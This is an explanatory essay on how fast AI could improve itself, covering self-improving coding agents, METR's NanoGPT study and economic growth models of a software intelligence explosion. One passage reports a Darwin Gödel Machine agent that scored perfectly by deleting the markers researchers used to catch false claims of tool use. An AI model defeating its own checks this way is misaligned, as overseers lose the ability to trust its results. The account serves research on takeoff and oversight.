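Byrnes argues that a much better algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He accepts that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when they could have come years earlier, but says it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases. He also notes that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize, and that the proof might still turn out to be short.

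The researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a more damaging objection in a reply to the post, which is that people will have an inefficient version of the new algorithm before they have an efficient one. They could run the inefficient version in a large data centre, perhaps combined with a language model, and it would already be useful. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before a gaming chip could train a superintelligence. A simple core also doesn't guarantee a quick result. Thirty pages could explain the core of a modern language model, but today's models took years of work. He also estimates that AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human play at Go to strongly superhuman play.

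Evolution provides some support for Greenblatt's view. It proceeds by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably combines many innovations, and researchers may have to discover them one at a time. However, people copying a finished brain could add those innovations in a different order from evolution, and the system might do little until they added the last important one.

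Byrnes answers that a half-finished brain-like AI would look unimpressive beside language models, and that by the time it could do something they can't, most of the work would be done. He adds that once researchers understood the outline of the brain's algorithm, about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers would help them fill in the details. Brain-like AI could therefore arrive suddenly, but these points give little reason to expect only 30 person-years of remaining work rather than several thousand.

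He finds some support in the history of language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that a new kind of machine learning gets close to its maximum efficiency quickly, without needing thousands of person-years of small improvements. He says that this is not strong evidence and that he has no experience training language models.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, argues that even if human-level AI needs a new approach, it would very likely use neural networks, as the brain does, and probably deep learning, the method of training many-layered networks that language models also use. If so, existing AI companies already have much of the necessary expertise, and the change might be closer to the invention of the chatbot than to starting again.

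In the 2025 post, Byrnes makes the separate claim that language models will never reach superintelligence, but he does not defend it there. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded in early 2026, he said that if someone had made him guess beforehand, he would probably have been surprised by how powerful language models had become. He also stopped using the word "plateau" for their future but still expected them to struggle with work unlike anything in their training data.

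In the discussion of the interview, he doubts that a model could build up new knowledge by training on its own conclusions. Some of them would be wrong, and training on them would reinforce the mistakes and lead to more. R-Zero's growing share of invalid questions is a small example of this problem. The objection is much weaker for a model that tests its conclusions through experiments or reliable checks before training on them.

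### How hard the algorithm is to find

The brain is proof that a physical system can learn a wide range of skills from a modest amount of data. It is less certain how hard it would be to build another such system. Evolution produced the brain without foresight, which suggests that it may not be very hard. But we would see that success even if evolution had failed on many other planets, because we could only have evolved on one where it succeeded.

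Yudkowsky explains the effect with locks. Suppose many people each have five hours to pick five locks, and each lock takes far longer than that on average. The few who succeed will have opened the hardest lock about as quickly as the others, so we can learn little from their times about which lock was hardest. In the same way, a very unlikely step in evolution could look easy afterwards. But such steps should be spread fairly evenly through the history of life, so one is unlikely to fall in a period as short as the few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. There probably wasn't one even in the 50 million years or so from a mouse-like ancestor to humans.

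This suggests that building an animal brain at all may have been the difficult part, and the human additions relatively easy. Engineers might build such a brain more easily than evolution did, since they can plan and study living brains, but these advantages have not been enough so far. By Byrnes's own account, dozens of theories try to explain what the layers of the cortex do, they contradict each other, and simulations based on them have no practical use.

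Automated AI researchers might discover how to achieve human sample efficiency even if they lack it themselves. Evolution produced that efficiency without learning from individual experience, though each of its trials was an animal's life in the real world. Patel says the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves open whether this would work.

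The speed of takeoff depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to test an idea. If Byrnes is right about the hardware, a few chips could train a candidate system in a couple of weeks, and a large number of AI researchers could try thousands of designs in parallel. Greenblatt expects the first working versions to need large data centres, in which case adding more AI researchers would help much less.

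## AI agents that improve training code and tools

AI agents already test hundreds of changes to training methods, though on small, conventional language models rather than brain-like systems. A language model edits a program, a computer runs the edited version and scores it, and the model uses the score to choose its next edit. Some agents work on the code that trains or runs an AI, while others improve the scaffold around an AI without changing its weights. Neither approach requires developers to gather more training data or teach the model a wider range of skills, so these systems are a good test of how far AI can improve without either.

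### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts that can be changed, and supplies a second program that scores the results. Gemini, Google's language model, generates edits. AlphaEvolve runs each edited program, stores the ones that score well, and gives some of them back to Gemini as starting points for further edits.

Google used several of AlphaEvolve's results in its own computing. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which make up much of the arithmetic in a neural network. This made one important *kernel*, a low-level routine that runs a calculation on a chip, 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

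Gemini had therefore slightly shortened its own training, which is literally recursive self-improvement. The overall gain was small because the kernel was a small part of the job. A 23 per cent speedup cuts the kernel's running time by about 19 per cent. If that saved 1 per cent of the total training time, the kernel took up only about 5 per cent of it, which is the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

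AlphaEvolve's main limitation, according to DeepMind, is that it works only on problems where a program can score the result. Speed is easy to measure, but people still had to decide that this kernel was worth improving. Chen and colleagues treat that decision as a separate problem from checking results. A more reliable scoring program would not help an agent choose what to work on.

### Faster training runs

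Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simpler system called autoresearch in March 2026. An agent receives a short program that trains a small language model. The agent edits the program, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. Karpathy left it running for about two days on nanochat, a small model whose training he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

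The agent found its changes on a model half as deep as the one in that final test, so they carried over to a larger model. But both models were tiny compared with those of the leading companies. Five-minute runs also favour changes that help early in training, so an agent that relies on them could reject a method that only helps later.

Anthropic reports much larger gains on a similar task. It gives its models code that trains a small language model and asks them to make the code run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

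That is a very large improvement in one research skill within a year, but it does not mean Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster. Code that can be made to run 52 times faster must have been very inefficient. AI companies have strong reasons to remove such waste from the code behind their most expensive training runs, so an agent would find much less to improve there.

### A harder test on NanoGPT

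For its July study, *Expenditure horizon* (2026), the AI evaluation non-profit METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. People had already spent two years improving the code. An earlier METR (2026) analysis counted 77 records by March 2026, which had cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes. Some of the project's ideas have spread to large models. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, for example, used Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights that contributors invented for the speedrun.

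An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would with the same money. The agent achieves more than people below that budget and less above it. The budget includes the cost of experiments, which many comparisons between people and AI leave out.

To measure how much work people need to improve the record, METR asked two leading contributors about six of their records. The six took about 140 hours and produced a combined improvement of 9.8 per cent. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. METR concluded that each 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, although METR doubts that this would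 hold over a wider range.

METR then had six models try to improve on a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Each could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the code again, because the agents had mistaken random variation for improvement. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 per cent. At the estimated human rate, spending $10,000 would have produced a speedup of about 4 per cent.

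The project's maintainer thought roughly 70 per cent of these two models' ideas were good enough to adopt, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of which adjusted the same few settings. Its best idea came from timing the steps of training, which led it to rewrite the data-loading code. Some other changes were too closely fitted to the contest. One stopped training a large part of the network when the model was just short of the target, which saved time but depended on knowing the exact target.

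The dollar figures are rough because they depend on how much a 1 per cent improvement costs people. Opus 4.8's estimated horizon of $3,300 falls to $120 if that cost is $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if it is $10,000. The agents also used their chips inefficiently, and experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better scaffold to make the same gains cheaper but probably not much larger.

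The study also leaves out people and agents working together, who might achieve much more than either alone. The Decoder noted that METR did not test the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The measure will stop working if agents improve so much that people never overtake them at any budget. METR says that if this happened across all of frontier AI development, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions.

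The history of NanoGPT may help explain why Anthropic saw a 52-fold speedup and METR only 1.5 per cent. The early records mostly applied techniques that other researchers had already published, and each 1 per cent speedup cost people only about $200. METR found that an original change took about eight times as much effort per 1 per cent as a copied one. Language models are trained on a great deal of published research, so they should be good at adding known techniques to code that lacks them. By March 2026 NanoGPT already had most of those techniques, and further progress required new ones.

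### Better scaffolds for the same model

Agents can also improve the software around a model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI described in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. Its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout the main experiment. Each new version of the agent attempted programming tasks, and the system saved working versions in an archive. It could return to any archived version, including mediocre ones, because a weak version sometimes led to a strong one several edits later.

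After 80 rounds, the agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on a second benchmark, Polyglot. The agent had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and a way to generate several solutions and choose between them. These changes also helped when the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with other models.

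Unlike AlphaZero, the Darwin Gödel Machine uses its programming skill to edit itself, so a version that programs better should also be better at making the next improvement. The experiments give this some support, since progress was worse when the original agent did all the editing. But people designed the archive and the rules for choosing which version to edit next, and the agent could not change them.

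In one test, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims. When a program can edit its own code, defeating a test may be easier than doing what the test is meant to measure.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points out that even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on external benchmarks and criteria that people designed. The paper distinguishes between getting better at a task within a fixed framework and getting better at improvement itself, and places virtually all current systems in the first group. The distinction is less clear for the Darwin Gödel Machine because it improves at programming by programming. Still, 80 rounds on two benchmarks are limited evidence that its gains would keep compounding.

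Scaffolds help partly by letting a model use more computation on each problem. Chen and colleagues cite research in which using extra compute for revision and search worked better than using it on a larger model. Revision helps less when the model has only its own judgement to rely on. In a study of literary translation with nine language models, a second pass mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less to make the translation faithful to the original. With Self-Refine, an early method in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer, the answers stopped improving after a few rounds.

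A scaffold can greatly affect a leading model's score. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that come without instructions and that people can solve in full. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent on a second harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to manage the model's *context*, the material it can consider at one time.

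A player in these games has to explore, work out the rules and remember them, so the benchmark tests a more general ability than writing fast code. The second harness raised Astra's score from well below the maximum to almost the maximum without changing its weights. With suitable help in handling what it had seen, Astra could evidently learn unfamiliar games better than the lower score suggested. Some gains in measured general ability therefore need no new training data.

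But the difference between the two scores does not measure self-improvement, because people at OpenAI designed the features and both scores come from the same finished model. A near-perfect score on small games also does not show that the same harness would make Astra much better at medicine or law, where success may depend on knowledge the model lacks. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general AI, and it uses the lower score to compare models.

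### Why the gains may come in spurts

Google's small saving from a faster kernel fits the growth-spurt model of Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI can speed up only the second of two necessary processes. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, the efficiency of the whole, *A*, follows from adding their compute costs:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose both efficiencies start at 1, so that each process uses half the compute. The total cost is 2 and overall efficiency is 0.5. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, the cost falls to 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and overall efficiency rises to about 0.91, which is 1.82 times the starting level. Another ten-fold gain adds very little:

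| Gain in the process AI can improve | Gain in the whole | Effect on the whole of a further 1 per cent gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 per cent |
| 10-fold | 1.82-fold | 0.09 per cent |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 0.01 per cent |
| Unlimited | 2-fold | None |

The right-hand column matters most for a self-improving loop. At first, progress on the second process makes training noticeably more efficient, which produces a more capable AI that improves the second process even faster. After a 100-fold gain, further progress on that process barely affects the AI's capabilities, so the AI also stops getting better at making improvements. The acceleration ends even though the second process could still improve a great deal.

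The size of the spurt depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If the second process uses 90 per cent of the compute at the start, the maximum gain is 10-fold instead of 2-fold. If efficiency otherwise rises about 2.5-fold a year, as it has for matching GPT-2's performance, a 2-fold gain equals about nine months of ordinary progress, and a 10-fold gain about two and a half years. A spurt could therefore be dramatic, especially if it took only a few months.

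A process may also have little room to improve. For instance, a kernel that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can at most double it. In the example with two equal processes, doubling the efficiency of the second would raise overall efficiency by only a third. Other parts of training have much more room to improve, since some algorithms have already improved by several orders of magnitude.

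The model assumes that both processes remain necessary. Researchers might find a way to train models that relies much less on the slow one, or AI might later learn to improve it, which would start another spurt. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little computing power, such as making finished models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network, where testing can take a lot. If they are right, the slow process is likely to be the one that needs large experiments.

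A second explanation for spurts is that agents soon make most of the improvements they are capable of. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. The robot quickly picks every apple within its reach. After that, running it longer or adding another robot of the same height achieves very little.

This would explain why agents can outperform people on a small budget and fall behind on a large one. Even if an agent beats a person when both have $1,000, running it twice wouldn't double the gain, because the agent would mostly look for the same improvements the second time. The starting point matters for the same reason. The record that METR used already contained some work by AI, so METR expected its agents to find less than they would have on code that only people had improved. METR also tried an older record,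 but the models' training data was contaminated, so those runs are hard to interpret.

In the NanoGPT runs, each doubling of spending on the newer models continued to bring roughly similar extra gains, at least into the thousands of dollars. The gain per dollar therefore fell quickly, but gains did not stop as suddenly as they would if the agents could find only a fixed set of easy improvements.

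On this model, each stronger generation of AI brings a jump in progress because it can find improvements that the previous one could not. Progress would keep accelerating only if each generation's improvements helped substantially in building the next. A 1.5 per cent saving in training time would hardly be enough. Several gains like Karpathy's 11 per cent, across many parts of AI development, would help more if they also worked on the largest models.

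### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Many different agents might keep finding improvements even if a single agent soon runs out. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a large collection of specialised systems could automate AI development without a general agent in charge. Drexler called these systems services and described a future of *comprehensive AI services*, in which they could together perform any task people wanted.

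Drexler argued that AI development consists of loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and that none of them requires competence at everything. If advances in AI can eventually automate any human task, they can automate each of these, and speeding up one helps with the others. The research system as a whole then improves itself without any single AI having to rewrite its own code. Drexler considered this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, because a general agent that could do all the same research by itself would be harder to build.

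He could already point to programs that searched for better network designs and rules for adjusting weights. People had to define what these programs searched through, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. AlphaEvolve can search a much wider range of programs, but it still needs a person to specify the goal.

Each of Drexler's services would be specialised, but the group would be general because it could develop new services. If people wanted a system for medical diagnosis, the development services would build it. This is close to Chalmers's suggestion that skill at building AI could substitute for skill at everything else, and both leave open where the medical data would come from.

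A specialised service may also need broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation, a well-defined task that benefits from knowledge of history, psychology, chemistry and engineering. His argument therefore gives little support to the idea that systems trained only on AI research could automate it, since a system built for that one job might still need very broad training data.

The main objection to Drexler's proposal is that difficult work doesn't divide neatly into services. Richard Ngo's essay *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) uses the writing of the essay itself as an example. Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations with Drexler, reading and background knowledge, and this impression kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another that did the writing. Developers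 could let a system learn its own way of dividing up the work, and Ngo expected this to perform better, but the system's parts would no longer be services with jobs that people understood.

Ngo also noted that people use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services needed the same abilities, building those abilities once, in a single system that could learn new tasks quickly, would be more efficient. Even if the services remained separate, solving unfamiliar problems would require a coordinator with a broad understanding of the world to combine them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would propose building the coordinator from services too, in which case they would disagree about whether a system made of services could compete with a unified one. Ngo accepted that services might replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AI.

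Developments since 2019 support parts of both views. AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the agents in METR's study all rely on general-purpose language models, none of which was trained on AI research alone, as Ngo's point about shared abilities would suggest. But in AlphaEvolve, Gemini only proposes edits, while ordinary software runs the search and keeps the results. Gemini's role is much closer to that of a service than to that of a general agent in charge of its own development.

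Ngo's objection applies more strongly to the work that these systems leave to people. An agent can test 700 changes to a training program without understanding why the program exists. Someone deciding whether to abandon that program and try a different kind of network has to weigh published results, failed experiments, available chips and what the finished model is for. That decision is hard to split into tasks that a computer can score within five minutes.

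## The software-only intelligence explosion model

The agents in METR's study worked on one small part of AI research. Suppose AI could do all of it, including deciding which lines of research to pursue, while the company running it bought no more chips. Economists use a simple growth model to work out whether progress would then speed up or slow down. In this model, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

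### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the underlying equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. For AI it reads:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is research labour, and *δ* is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When *β* is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, the growth rate of *A* falls as *A* rises.

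Now let AI supply the labour. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so labour is proportional to compute times efficiency, or *L* = *CA*. Putting this into the equation gives:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With compute fixed, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A* raised to the power *λ* − *β*, so it rises as the algorithms improve if *λ* is greater than *β* and falls if *λ* is smaller. Economists usually express the condition for accelerating progress as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/*β* is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

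Each doubling of efficiency takes 2 to the power *β* − *λ* times as long as the last. The table shows what this means when *λ* is 1 and the first doubling takes six months:

| | *β* = 0.8 (*r* = 1.25) | *β* = 1 (*r* = 1) | *β* = 1.25 (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | The same | 1.19 times |
| First four doublings, in months | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 |
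| Time for a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) | 35 months | 5 years | 12 years |
| Time for a millionfold gain (twenty doublings) | 43 months | 10 years | 82 years |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | 46 months | Never | Never |

The equation gives an infinite gain at 46 months, but no algorithm can be infinitely efficient, so it must stop applying before then. The earlier rows are more informative because they show that a modest difference in *r* changes the time needed for a millionfold gain from a lifetime to under four years.

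A loop with *r* below 1 can still be fast at first. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, efficiency would rise about 30-fold within a year before slowing down.

The letter *r* has another meaning in some of this literature. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β*, which is 1.2 in the left-hand column and 0.75 in the right-hand one. Both versions of *r* cross 1 at the same point, but they aren't otherwise interchangeable. If *λ* is 1, an *r* of 2 on Ord's definition would mean that ideas never became harder to find.

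### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI automates any research by comparing the growth of a field's human workforce with the improvements it produced. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) collects such estimates, relying mostly on work by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's best data come from computer vision, where it measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated *r* at 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4.

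Epoch's central estimates of *r* for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson's rough comparison for algorithms in general suggests an *r* of around 4, since efficiency on large problems typically improved by 28 per cent a year while the American programming workforce grew by about 7 per cent.

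They then raised their best guess to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out improvements made after pre-training, such as better scaffolds, and the value of entirely new capabilities. Holding hardware fixed lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the threshold.

The September 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* explains why the historical figures are hard to interpret. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the gains that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from more chips. Counting researchers is also difficult. AlphaGo Zero's network design came from image recognition, so a count of people working on Go would miss some of the effort behind it, while a broader count would include many people whose work had nothing to do with Go.

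Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from the computer vision figure and adjusted it step by step:

| Step | Median *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Add the gain in capability from more efficient training | 2.8 |
| Add scaffolds, prompting and other improvements after pre-training | 4 |
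| Remove growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| Remove the chance to invent algorithms for ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy improvements running out by 2030 | 1.2 |

They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the final figure and estimate about a 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates. Several steps are judgements, and changing one can move the result across the threshold. Without the adjustment for capability, the result is about 0.6.

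The step for experimental compute affects the result nearly as much. Davidson and Houlden elsewhere assume that labour and compute contribute equally to research. If past compute had grown as fast as the workforce, stopping its growth would halve *r* from 4 to 2, not just reduce it to 3, and the final figure would be about 0.8. They make a smaller deduction because the most important experiments use almost as much compute as the leading models. Those models have grown, so companies may not be able to run many more such experiments than before.

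### How large the explosion might be

An *r* above 1 implies that progress would accelerate, but it doesn't determine how much progress would happen before the acceleration ended. To estimate that, Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after a company replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour would rise 900-fold, and the company would add no chips.

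They expected this to make software progress only about 8 times as fast at first (range 2 to 32), because the AIs would duplicate some of each other's work and have to share the same chips for experiments. In one survey they used, five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of 2 to 20.

The simulation also assumes a limit on how efficient algorithms can become, set at 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times the efficiency of the first system able to automate AI research. As software approaches this limit, *r* falls steadily to zero. An explosion therefore starts slowing down well before the limit, when *r* drops below 1.

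The results give a roughly 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and a 20 per cent chance of at least ten years' worth. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, which includes the effect of added chips, so three years' worth would require about six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT were about three years apart.

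Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They assume that no one pauses the work to check its safety, which speeds up progress in the simulation, and that the company never adds chips, which slows it down. The model's most useful result is that an explosion could be important without being extreme. Even if *r* starts above 1, three years of progress in one year is much more likely than ten years of progress in one year.

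### The need for experimental compute

One argument is that compute would hold back an explosion because researchers need it to test their ideas. Davidson and Houlden account for this by modelling research effort as *L*^*α* × *K*^(1−*α*), where *L* is research labour and *K* is the compute available for experiments. If *α* is 0.5, doubling the labour without adding compute raises research effort by about 41 per cent. Progress can accelerate with compute fixed only if *α* times the return to research effort as a whole exceeds 1.

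Compute's weight is therefore crucial, and the evidence for it conflicts. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, each input's weight should match its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models, which would leave roughly two-thirds for compute. But in interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by only 40 per cent, which implies a weight of about 0.22.

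The difference can decide the answer. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They collect estimates that staff at leading companies grows two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. Their estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 1.5-fold to 3-fold for pre-training, and from 3.5-fold to 10-fold for the whole process of building a model. Taking the top of each range and 2.5-fold for staff growth, and assuming that compute for experiments has grown as fast as the stock of chips, gives the following returns to AI labour when compute is fixed:

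| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | If compute's weight is two-thirds | If compute's weight is 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Only the bottom right-hand figure is above 1. The calculation is rough, because researchers' guesses about the effects of a cut in their own compute may not hold for a whole company. But it shows that the result depends heavily on two numbers that nobody outside the companies knows well.

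Compute could also impose a firmer limit. In the formula above, more labour always helps, even if it helps less and less. A more general formula allows for research effort that hits a ceiling:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here *γ* is the weight on compute, and *ρ* reflects how easily one input can replace the other. When *ρ* is negative, research needs both inputs. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and effort approaches a maximum set by compute. Davidson examines this case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. With *ρ* at −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, the exact limit is 2⁵, or 32.

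That would rule out unlimited acceleration, but a thirtyfold speedup would still transform the field. Under this formula, the important question for the next few years may be how large the speedup can get.

There are several ways around the shortage. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

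Running experiments with less compute helps less if the leading models keep growing. A more efficient algorithm lets a company repeat an old experiment with less compute, but the company may then use it to train a more powerful model, and testing ideas for that model takes as much compute as before. Small experiments may also miss important improvements, because those that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and confirm, as Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*.

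### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when the price of staff relative to compute rises by 1 per cent.

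If this elasticity is above 1, AI labour can make up for fixed compute, and progress accelerates as long as *λ* is greater than *β*. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress could accelerate indefinitely only if *β* were negative, meaning that each improvement made the next one easier to find. Human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

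Their first calculation measured compute in the usual way, by the number of operations. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

The second calculation used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. By this measure, experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper, because the models grew so quickly. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

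We can't tell from the data which calculation is right. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant in their data, so the second estimate depends heavily on changes in staff numbers. The ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. An error in the ratio would not affect the elasticities if it were the same size every year, but it could if the true ratio changed over time.

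The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though not statistically distinguishable from it. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

### Testing the bottleneck directly

More historical data of this kind would not help much, because labour, compute and data all grew together. Experiments could separate their effects. A company could give similar researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they achieved. It could also test whether methods found on small models work on large ones, or combine old algorithms with new training data to see how much of the improvement came from the data. But testing a method at the scale of a leading model costs about as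 much as training one, so only a few companies could do it.

Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials of this sort. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark published in October, has since tested part of the question with AIs as the researchers instead of people. It gave Claude Opus 5 a set of research tasks and varied how much the model thought, using low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. In a fourth version, the model had to keep working between experiments until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The benchmark scores research by a *compute multiplier*, which expresses better research as an equivalent increase in compute.

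The score rose with the amount of thinking across the four versions, so thinking can make up for some experimental compute, as the optimists claim. But the comparison used only six tasks and one model, and the rising score doesn't show where the gains would end. The model also searched the literature much more widely when it thought for longer. If much of the improvement came from applying published ideas, it could shrink once those ideas ran out, as gains did for people working on NanoGPT.

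### Ord on generation time

An AI researcher may have to wait for model training as well as compute. In the growth equation, an improvement immediately adds to the research workforce. In practice, a company often has to train a new model before it can use the improvement, and training a leading model can take months. Ord calls the time needed to complete one cycle of improvement the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity at a finite date.

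He argues that a vertical asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, because infinitely many generations have to fit into a finite time. If every generation takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount to the ability of the last, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

The time each generation takes must also shrink quickly enough. If successive generations take a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, they all fit into one year. If they take a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, they still get shorter, but their total grows without limit. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs exactly when the generation times have a finite total and the gains add up without limit. When the total time is finite, even a fixed gain in each generation is enough.

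The generation time is different from the doubling time. If every generation takes six months but the first doubles ability, the second quadruples it and the third multiplies it by 16, the doubling time halves with each generation. Ability then grows much faster than exponentially, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time. In Yudkowsky's example, computer designers produce infinitely many doublings in four years because faster computers also shorten each generation.

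In the earlier example with *r* at 1.25, a minimum generation time rules out the asymptote but not a rapid takeoff. Suppose that each generation doubles efficiency and takes at least a month to train. The equation predicts doublings of a month or less after about 13 doublings, a little over three years in. Efficiency has by then risen about 8,000-fold, and from then on it doubles once a month instead of heading towards infinity.

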